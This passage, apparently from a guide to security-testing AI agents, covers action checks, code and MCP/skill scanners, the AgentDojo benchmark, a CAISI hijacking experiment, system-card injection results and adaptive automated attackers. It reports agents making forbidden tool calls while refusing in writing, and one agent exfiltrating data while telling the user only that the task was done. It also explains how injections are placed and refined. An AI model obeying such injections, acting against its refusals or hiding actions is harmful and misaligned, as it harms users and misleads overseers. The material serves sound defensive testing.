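For the example, this gives (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 2%, the true rate. But the tester has to estimate both error rates from replies that people have labelled, and when successes are rare, a small error in those estimates can change the result a lot. If the tester believes that the judge flags 11% of failures, the corrected rate is 0.8%, and at 9% it is 3.2%. Labelling 100 failures by hand would estimate that rate only to within about six percentage points. The correction also improves only the overall success rate, so the tester still doesn't know which 18 of the 116 flagged replies are real successes.

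### Checking what the agent did

An agent often does harm through its actions, many of which can be checked automatically, whereas the harm from a chatbot is usually in its words, which need interpretation. A program can search the outbox for an email to a stranger, compare a file with an earlier copy, or read the query that reached the database. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, checks the state of its simulated environment in this way.

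An agent can carry out a forbidden action and still refuse the request in its reply. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance, then tried to get them to make forbidden tool calls. All six sometimes refused in writing after making the forbidden call. With a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 attack runs. With one that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. A judge that read only the replies would have counted all of these as failed attacks. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same mismatch at a rate of 33.6% across seven open-weight models.

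These cases vary in how harmful they are. Cartagena and Teixeira counted a reply as a refusal only if it revealed none of the personal data planted in the tools, so a user who asked for patient records would not have received them. The damage may be small if the forbidden call only looked something up, but if it exported a file or sent an email, the refusal came too late to stop it.

An attacker may also want the agent to hide the attack from the user. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with 43 injections, one of which succeeded. The agent sent the data out and told the user only that the requested task was done. One case proves little, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) studied concealment in a public competition that collected more than 8,000 successful attacks across 13 models.

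Checks on actions also produce errors, and Shaw found several in an existing benchmark. The benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent used any tool the attacker wanted it to use. But the user's task often needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the injection and did its job could count as hijacked. Scored this way, 56 of 258 recorded runs (21.7%) were successful attacks. When Shaw also checked what the agent had done with the tool, only three of the same runs (1.2%) were.

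The benchmark also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injections to the agents, yet each run counted as an attack. Another model couldn't call tools, so it could never do what an attacker asked, which would have looked like perfect security. Shaw worked alone with a small set of tests, and the size of these errors may be unusual. But such errors are easy to make, and a tester can guard against them by confirming that the agent read the hostile text and can complete an ordinary task.

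Even a careful rule can flag behaviour that no attack caused. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests triggered the check for forbidden actions. In one of these runs, a user asked DeepSeek V3.2 to verify a single logging setting, and the model fetched the entire configuration. A company might still want to know that its agent does this.

For the example assistant, some checks are simple to write. If the known template works, the outbox should contain an email to an address that the employee never mentioned. The unchecked command would show up on the server. Detecting the ignored access level requires a rule that accounts for who is logged in and which fields that person may see.

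The disguised step is harder to detect because the employee did ask the assistant to write to the supplier. The assistant uses the right tool and writes to the right recipient, but it includes internal details that don't belong in the message. Either someone has to specify those details in the check, or a model or a person has to read the email. For the poisoned calendar entry, the tester has to inspect the assistant's saved notes after the first session and its outgoing mail after the later one. A check that runs only at the end of the first session will find nothing in the outbox and record the attack as failed.

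## Scanning the agent's code, tools and servers

Many serious flaws in agents are ordinary software bugs that an attacker reaches through the language model, and a tester can often find them faster in the code than through the chat window.

The example assistant's unchecked command is a case of command injection. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly, such as an internal page that returns passwords. An over-broad credential gives a tool more access than it needs. Agents also load tools from servers and packages that strangers wrote, and these may contain any of these bugs or be malicious from the start.

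### From a prompt to a dangerous function

Researchers call command injection and request forgery taint-style vulnerabilities. Text from outside the program is tainted until the program has checked it, and the program is vulnerable if tainted text can reach a dangerous function, called a sink. One common sink is `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes such a path in a popular open-source agent, whose developers have since fixed it. The agent had three search tools, one of which was supposed to check permissions first. A user could ask for a search with a permission check and include a certain keyword, a colon and some text. The model chose the matching tool and copied the user's words into its input. The tool found the keyword and passed the text after the colon to `eval`, so the server ran whatever code the user had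 typed there.

The model did only what the user asked. The mistake was the developer's, who treated the model's output as safe.

These paths are hard to trace from the code alone because the model picks the tool while the agent is running. The code often looks the tool up by name, so a scanner can't always determine which function comes next. Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith, an earlier tool that looks for such paths in source code, on 20 agents. It reported 10 real flaws and 332 false alarms.

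### How AgentFuzz works

Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz to confirm each path by running the agent. It is a fuzzer, a program that feeds many varied inputs to another program to make it fail. AgentFuzz works backwards from the sinks:

1. It searches the source code for every call to a function on a list of known sinks. From each call it traces back through the functions that lead there.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions, guesses what the tool is for and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use it.
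3. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions run and scores the attempt.
4. It picks a high-scoring request and changes it. If the agent used the wrong tool, a model rewords the request. If the agent used the right tool but the input failed a check in the code, a constraint solver works out a value that would pass, and AgentFuzz puts that value into the request.
5. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command and watches whether it arrives intact.

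The score in the third step is:

score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1/x) − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the intended path. The variable x is the number of steps left to the sink, and P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz reuses the same request or path. S has much more influence than x, which is sensible when the paths can't be fully mapped from the code. Without S, AgentFuzz found 27 flaws instead of 34.

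Those 34 flaws were previously unknown and affected 14 of the 20 agents, all popular open-source projects. AgentFuzz had examined 828 calls to sinks, and Liu and colleagues found no false alarms among its reports. By publication, the flaws had received 23 CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, although one passage in the paper gives 27. A run used an average of 0.69 million tokens per agent, which cost no more than $6.90.

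The number of flaws AgentFuzz missed is less clear. The paper reports that it found 97% of the known flaws, but nearly all the flaws on that list had been found by AgentFuzz itself. As a better test, the researchers manually reviewed 83 calls that AgentFuzz had classified as safe and found that one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws in total, though a single case is compatible with anything from one to about fifty. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, but in this case the agent stored the attacker's text and passed it to the sink only after a second message.

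People also adapted each agent so that AgentFuzz could monitor it, and afterwards replaced the harmless commands with hostile ones to see whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. All 34 flaws were exploitable, but 14 required an added prompt injection and five required a sandbox escape. Some developers had relied on instructing the model to reject dangerous requests where a check in the code would have been safer.

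Later tools apply the method to other flaws. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, which looks for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. The tool found 36 new flaws in 16 of 20 agents. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) addresses flaws that involve several tools in sequence.

### Servers that supply tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it accepts. The model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool, and the server runs it and returns the result. The protocol specifies the format of these messages but includes no check that a tool matches its description.

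A server can be dangerous because its description contains hidden instructions or because its code has a bug, and different scanners look for these two problems. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), MCP-Scan inspects tool descriptions and the agent's connection settings, and Cisco's MCP Scanner looks for poisoned descriptions and tools with too many privileges. To find bugs in the server's code, a scanner has to examine the code or test the running server.

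In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) combined the two. Like AgentFuzz, their tool traces paths to sinks and then rewrites prompts until an agent reaches one. They compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 servers in which two experts had found no such flaws.

| Scanner | What it examines | Vulnerable servers missed | Sound servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
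| MCPSafetyScanner | The running tools, without the code | 63.8% | 43.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Descriptions and server details | 73.1% | 24.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | The code and the running server | 7.7% | 0% |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, since 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were in the set only because VIPER-MCP had found them. If it found all 67 again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%. That is still far lower than either rival's, though Cisco's scanner was tested on bugs that its method can't detect.

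Sun and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source projects and found 106 new flaws, confirming each with a successful attack. In one server, a tool inserted a file path into a system command. The agent's model kept sanitizing the suspicious characters in the path, so the attack needed eight rounds of rewording to get them through. A tester who tried only once or twice might have concluded that the server was safe.

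VIPER-MCP's results depend heavily on which model writes the attacks. In a separate trial on the 130 vulnerable servers, it succeeded against up to 88 when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, but at most two with Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to write them.

Simpler scanners can also be accurate on familiar bugs. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) used fixed rules to flag 41 servers, and a manual check found only four false alarms. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked 120 files in which its scanner had found nothing and identified real problems in two. Most files are clean, so this result doesn't mean that the scanner catches 98% of flaws, and even a low miss rate per file can leave many flaws undiscovered across thousands of servers. The study also documents servers that change without notice while keeping the same name, so a clean scan is worth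 repeating.

### Skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, and often scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. The agent loads the skill when a user's request seems to match it. An attacker can hide malicious code in the scripts or put a prompt injection in the instructions.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. They had generated most of the malicious skills themselves and confirmed the behaviour of those by running them. These are five of the results, with false-alarm rates calculated from the study's counts:

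| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 63.6% |

Malicious skills are rare, so most scanner alerts are false alarms. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills in one marketplace, or about 19 per thousand. At that rate, Cisco's scanner with a language model would catch about 18 malicious skills in every thousand and flag about 360 harmless ones. Snyk's scanner would flag only about 20 harmless skills but catch just five or six of the 19 malicious ones.

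The rates also vary widely between collections of skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that Cisco's Skill Scanner found 10 of 65 malicious skills with no false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it found 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. The studies used different skills and alarm thresholds, so neither result predicts how the scanner would perform on a company's own collection.

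Testing scanners on real attacks can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, and 81% of them came from two accounts. When they ranked scanners on only these skills, VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, rose from near the bottom to the top. The best scanner for malicious code caught 98.4% of it but did far worse on prompt injections.

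In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem with detectors they trained themselves. On skills from sources outside the training data, their strongest detector caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to classify unfamiliar skills as malicious.

With error rates this high, scanners often contradict each other. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners disagreed on 38% of the 61,990 listings they had all checked. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners and found that 72% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of them.

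Running a skill and watching what it does may help. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that its tool caught 96% of harmful skills this way with a 4% false-alarm rate, while scanners that used a language model to read the same skills had false-alarm rates of 43% to 54%. These are the developers' own results. For now, a company that uses a dozen skills should have someone read them, which is quick because most of a skill is plain text. A marketplace with tens of thousands of skills can't have people read them all, so it has to use scanners to choose which ones they read.

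### What the source code leaves out

Code scanners can cover much more code than people can. Liu and colleagues considered it infeasible to review all 828 sink calls from just 20 agents by hand. VIPER-MCP took about 15 minutes per server in a sample of 500. A company can also run a fixed set of rules after every code change and get consistent results, whereas a human tester may get bored and skip a function that looked fine last time. For well-known bugs with a recognisable sink, companies have little reason to pay a person to do the first search.

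This advantage depends on having the source code, which AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP both need. Both also need to run the program with extra monitoring. If an agent uses a tool server that another company hosts, the agent's owner may see only the tool descriptions. Testing the live server is then the main option, and it requires the host's permission.

Live tests can also reveal flaws that depend on how a server is set up. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some allowed request forgery against a cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can fetch its own credentials. The source code may show that the server will fetch any address, but the damage depends on where the server runs and what those credentials allow. VIPER-MCP does not cover deployment settings, authentication or errors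 in business logic.

A scanner has no reason to flag a powerful tool that works exactly as its developer intended, such as one that deletes customer records. Someone who knows the business has to judge whether the company should have given that tool to an agent that reads email from strangers.

### The example assistant under a code scan

A simple rule could flag the unchecked command in seconds, and AgentFuzz or VIPER-MCP could then confirm that a request reaches it. The tester has to choose the settings carefully, because the assistant is supposed to run scripts. A scanner that ignores every tool designed to run code might miss this flaw, even though nobody intended a file name to become a command.

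The report would probably still understate the danger, because AgentFuzz assumes the attacker can talk to the agent directly, which here means an employee. It wouldn't find that a supplier's email could lead the assistant to run the same command, so a person would have to connect the two flaws.

The ignored access level is only partly visible in the code. Someone reading it can see that the database tool never checks who is asking. But a taint scanner looks for hostile text that reaches a dangerous function, and a clerk's request produces a normal database query. A scanner can report a missing check only if something indicates that the check should be there. A developer could write a rule that every query for payment details must first check the user's role, but anyone who thought to write that rule would probably have found the flaw already.

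A language model that reviews code has a better chance of detecting that the tool ignores the user's identity. Such reviewers do well on known bugs. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a study built on the security company Snyk's own benchmark, Claude Code with Opus 5 found 81 known vulnerabilities, an average of about 76% of those in each part of the test. It also reported 24 findings outside the benchmark's list, the kind a company would have to check by hand. With a conventional scanner as well, it found 80 known vulnerabilities and reported 17 other findings.

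Even a good reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the agent shows clerks payment details they shouldn't see. The rule against it might exist only in a staff handbook, and the database might enforce its own restrictions, which would make the code safe. A tester can settle a reviewer's strong suspicion in a minute by logging in as a clerk and asking the agent for the details.

A code scan won't find the known template or the disguised step, since both depend on how the model responds to an email. It could help with the poisoned calendar entry if someone configured it to treat calendar text as tainted and the assistant's memory as a sink. It would then show that an outsider's words can end up in the saved notes. Somebody would have to run both sessions to find out whether those notes later make the assistant leak customer data.

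## What agent security benchmarks measure

A tester has to give a model a hostile email to learn how it responds. An agent security benchmark does this many times under controlled conditions, with a fixed set of tasks, attacks and success checks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that CAISI later used for its hijacking tests and that researchers were still using in 2026.

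### One AgentDojo scenario, step by step

AgentDojo simulates four workplaces, each with its own data and tools. Each scenario pairs a user task, which is a legitimate request such as paying a bill, with an injection task, which is an attacker's goal such as sending a security code to a stranger. AgentDojo tries every pairing within a workplace.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Scenarios |
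|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These numbers are for the first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a total of more than 900 scenarios.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments, and the attacker wants a security code from the inbox. The scenario then runs like this:

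1. AgentDojo loads an invented inbox, calendar and cloud drive.
2. It inserts the attack into a placeholder in the data, here the description of an appointment. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so AgentDojo can choose a place the agent will have to read.
3. The agent receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and calls the calendar tool.
4. The tool returns the day's appointments, and one of them contains the attacker's instructions.
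5. The agent carries on until it gives a final answer. On the way it may or may not look up the code and email it.
6. Two short programs check the result. One compares the agent's answer and the final data with what the user wanted. The other looks for an email to the attacker that contains the code.

Debenedetti and colleagues chose to score agents with programs rather than a model judge, partly because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete the task when asked directly, a failed attack is no evidence that it resisted the injection.

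### Security and usefulness

To tell a secure agent from an incompetent one, AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of scenarios in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker's goal is met.

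In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often followed the injection and then failed to carry out the attacker's task. An attack can also do damage without reaching its goal. Under attack, most models' completion rate for user tasks fell by 10 to 25 percentage points.

The same scores help to evaluate defences. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that stopped the agent whenever a tool result looked like an injection, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. A simpler defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside data. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. In 17% of the scenarios, though, the user's task already required every tool the attacker needed. The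 example assistant's disguised step is such a case, because the assistant has to email the supplier to arrange a visit.

An attack's success rate also depends heavily on its wording. AgentDojo's strongest stock attack addressed the model and the user by name. Against GPT-4o, a version with neutral terms for both worked 45.8% of the time. Calling the model by a rival's name cut that to 23.7%, and getting the user's name wrong cut it to 23.2%. A tester who uses the default settings and forgets to change a name could report about half the true rate.

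### Benchmarks for browsers, terminals and desktops

The agents in AgentDojo act through structured tool calls that return text. Many newer agents operate a browser, a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a whole desktop, where an attacker has more places to hide instructions.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), which came after browser benchmarks such as WASP, contains 38,675 web pages with injected attacks, labelled by site type, injection position, attacker's goal and language. It keeps the text of observed injections and rewrites the rest of each page to protect privacy. The paper also notes that one agent may read a page as text while another sees an image of it, and that converting the page can remove or alter the injection. Two agents can then get different scores because only one of them received the attack.

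For agents that work in a terminal, such as coding assistants, *INFUSE* (2026) labels each injection with the channel it came through. Developers can then see whether an agent trusts one channel, such as code comments, more than it should. A single overall rate would not show this. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that run computer networks will take an action when the only authorisation for it appears in an untrusted document, such as a log or a support ticket. Its survey of earlier work mentions AgentDyn, which extends testing to more open-ended tasks.

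Computer-use agents click and type on a screen as a person would. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) presents a browser benchmark of 793 runs and cites RedTeamCUA, whose test environments combine websites with a desktop operating system. It also cites AIShellJack, a study in which hidden prompts succeeded 84% of the time against the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor.

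### The January 2025 hijacking experiment

In January 2025, an experiment by the US government body now called CAISI showed how much a benchmark score depends on the attacks used. CAISI tested an agent built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The model was much more robust to AgentDojo's existing attacks than its predecessor, and one of the best available. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

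CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of Workspace user tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the Travel, Slack and Banking environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

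The model is long out of date, and neither figure describes current ones, but the result still shows how a benchmark score can be misread. The 11% correctly measured how the model handled attacks that predated it, but anyone who read it as the model's general resistance would have been badly wrong. One model on one benchmark is enough to show this problem, though how well published defences hold up against attackers who adapt is a larger subject.

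CAISI also looked separately at five attacker goals:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a stranger a login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day
- stealing and deleting the user's five largest files, then demanding a ransom

The average success rate was 57%, but that combines attacks as different as a harmless email and a ransom attack. The malicious script was the most worrying case, because it succeeded often and could give the attacker access to everything else on the computer. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against ignoring it for that reason.

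When CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### Repeated attempts

If an attack has a fixed chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 57%, this gives an 82% chance of at least one success after two attempts. After 25 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is less than one in a billion, yet CAISI's average reached only 80%.

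The reason is that 57% was an average over different tasks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the five tasks had success rates of 95%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 0%, which average 57%. After 25 attempts, the first three are practically certain to have succeeded, the fourth has a 99.6% chance, and the fifth has no chance. The new average is 79.9%, almost exactly what CAISI observed. For a given average, the formula gives its highest result when every task has the same rate, so variation between tasks always lowers the result.

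A company can't calculate what a persistent attacker would achieve from a published single-attempt success rate. The result will usually overstate the attacker's average success across tasks and understate it on the weakest task. It is better to repeat the attempts and report each scenario separately.

### When no attack succeeds

An agent's true attack success rate can be above zero even if every attack in a test fails. If the true rate is p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 300 attacks all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

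This bound applies only to attacks from the same source as the 300. Suppose CAISI had run AgentDojo's old attacks 300 times and none had worked. The 1% bound would have been valid for those attacks, but the new ones could still have succeeded 81% of the time. Running the old attacks more times would make the estimate for them more precise but wouldn't add any information about new ones.

The attempts also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios are less informative than one attempt at each of 300, because an attack that fails in a scenario will often fail there again for the same reason.

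### Prompt injection in the 2026 system cards

A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives unusually detailed figures on prompt injection. Some come from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Gray Swan, a security company, runs the benchmark and builds it from entries to a public competition. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks across 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. If every scenario had been equally hard, the formula above would predict about 38% for Sol after 15 attempts, so the difficulty varied a lot here too.

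OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has results from a larger selection of Gray Swan's attacks.

| Model | Reported by | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 2.0% | Off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | 20.0% | Whatever the public service included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | 27.0% | Not specified |
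| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | 8.5% | On |

Sol's rate is 20% in one card and 27% in the other. Comparisons within each card are useful, and Astra is clearly an improvement on Sol. But Opus 5 and Astra faced different attacks with different safeguards, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for Sol. However, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models against injection, so a high score partly reflects training against the same kind of attacker. Gray Swan's test is better evidence of how Astra handles attacks from other sources.

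Anthropic ran three further tests, with attacks refined by software or by professional red teamers. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Broken with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
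| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |

The coding and computer-use tests had almost the same rate of successful attempts, but the successes were distributed very differently. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, where about one in 13 attempts worked, and no attempt succeeded in the other 13 scenarios. This breakdown is far more useful to a developer than the overall computer-use rate of 0.54%, because it shows which scenario to investigate first.

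A model's resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. Claude Mythos 5 was close to Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, at 2.6% within 15 attempts, and slightly better in the coding test. But in the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, eight times the rate for Opus 5. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo to test whether the security ranking of 13 models stays the same when the attack arrives by a different route.

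The browser test result attracted the most attention, including a report in The Decoder titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios in auto mode, which combines probes that inspect incoming data with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, they broke 11. Even the result with safeguards only puts the rate of breakable scenarios below about 2.3%, and only for scenarios and attacks like Anthropic's. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) was more careful in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writing that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

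Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Other developers have published less. When Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's newest Opus model, VentureBeat compared four companies' documents and found no injection benchmark in Google's document for Gemini 3 and only AgentDojo in Meta's.

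### What a score can and can't tell a company

Benchmarks are good for comparing models under the same conditions. A company choosing between two models for its assistant learns something useful if the same attacks succeed ten times as often against one of them. Human testers can't easily provide this comparison, because they rarely attack two systems in exactly the same way.

Benchmarks also make good regression tests. As with garak's fixed prompts, the company can rerun the same scenarios after each model update to check that nothing has got worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,100 independent runs of each version. If it ran AgentDojo's original 629 scenarios once each, it would often miss such a change.

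Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. Anthropic has stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two of its injection tests for the same reason.

A low attack success rate, even on a new benchmark, is weak evidence about a particular deployment because the benchmark doesn't test the company's own tools and permissions. *BrowseSafe++* acknowledges that attacks on real websites may differ from those in a benchmark, so scores may not indicate how well an agent will do in use. Anthropic ran its browser test in its own product, Claude Cowork, with its own safeguards around the model, so a company that puts the same model into other software can't assume it gets the same protection.

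Benchmarks can also overstate the risk of a successful attack. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests could refine their attacks on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the deployment and risks detection with each attempt.

Testers can bring benchmark attacks closer to a real deployment. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing company agents that can visit only approved websites and so can't reach a benchmark's hostile pages. The tool sits between the agent and the web and inserts attacks into real pages from the approved sites. It draws on 820 attack texts from six published benchmarks. This tests the company's own agent and whatever filters it has, though still with attacks that other people wrote for other systems.

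### The example assistant on a benchmark

If the company runs the assistant's model through AgentDojo, it will probably find that the model obeys well-known injections. That suggests the known template may work on the assistant, but someone still has to confirm that the real assistant obeys it when it arrives by email.

The standard scenarios would miss the other four flaws. AgentDojo's strongest stock attack presents the attacker's goal as an extra task to do first, whereas the disguised step looks like part of the booking the employee asked for. The unchecked command is in the company's own script tool, which AgentDojo doesn't include. CAISI gave its agent a command line to test whether the model would run a stranger's program, but a model that always refused could still pass a dangerous file name to a badly written tool.

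An assistant that ignores users' access levels might even score higher as a result. AgentDojo treats the user as legitimate and checks whether the agent did what the user asked. If a clerk asked for a customer's payment details without permission to see them, and the assistant supplied them, a usefulness check written this way would record a success.

AgentDojo can place an attack in a calendar entry, but each scenario ends after one user task. Debenedetti and colleagues noted in 2024 that the benchmark didn't yet cover users who give an agent several tasks over time. An attacker could then inject an instruction to wait for a suitable task, which is much like how the poisoned calendar entry works.

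The company can do better by writing its own scenarios, since AgentDojo accepts new tools, tasks and attacks. Ten typical employee requests paired with six attacker goals would give 60 scenarios, or 1,500 runs at 25 attempts each. One scenario could cover two sessions, with a check of the saved notes after the first. Another could use a clerk's login and count any payment details in the reply as a failure. Someone must suspect a flaw before writing a scenario for it, so this is a poor way to discover the disguised step. But once a tester has found it, the company can add a scenario for it and check after every update that the assistant still resists it.

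## Automated attackers that adapt to the target

Staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute raised the attack success rate on a hijacking benchmark from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks for one model. Programs can now do much of that work by running adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the target does. A human tester spends much of the day trying something, watching it fail and trying something better. These programs therefore come closer to the tester's job than a library of static attacks, which stay the same whatever the target does.

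### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as one loop:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score: run each candidate against the target and rate the result.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use them to change what the attacker writes next.

The attacker repeats the loop until an attack succeeds or it has used up its query budget, the number of times it may run the target. Garak's Agent Breaker runs a short version of this loop, with five attempts per tool. Attackers in research make hundreds of attempts.

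The loop needs a score that distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts. If the score records only success or failure, and every early attempt fails, the attacker can only guess what to try next.

An attacker with access to a model's internals can calculate how small changes to the text would affect the output, but this is slow. One such method, GCG, makes about 256,000 queries to find a suffix of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, consider these attacks unreliable against language models and recommend methods that work with ordinary text. Those methods can work from the agent's output alone, so a company can also use them when its agent runs on another company's model.

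### Evolutionary search

In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites earlier attacks. The version that Nasr and colleagues used keeps a pool of past attacks. In each round, it gives Gemini 2.5 Pro some of the best attacks and some chosen at random, along with their scores and the agent's responses. Gemini writes eight new versions. The program plants each one in the test environment and runs the agent. Another model, the critic, then rates how close each attack came to its goal on a scale from 1 to 10.

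A pool that kept only the top scorers would soon fill up with near copies of one attack. To prevent this, the program sorts attacks into a grid by their length and by how much they differ from the others, and keeps the best one in each cell. A short attack with a score of 6 can then survive even if several long ones score 8. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler version with a single pool. They found that the grid did better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

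An older method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), arranges the rewrites as a tree. It writes several versions of each promising attack and drops the branches that a judge model scores poorly.

### Training the attacker itself

An evolutionary search changes only the input to the model that writes the attacks, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making it more likely to write attacks like those that scored well. The trained model can then write attacks for many different tasks, so reinforcement learning is more practical for a developer who wants thousands of attacks.

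A common form of this training has the model write a group of attacks on the same task and compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight attacks and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

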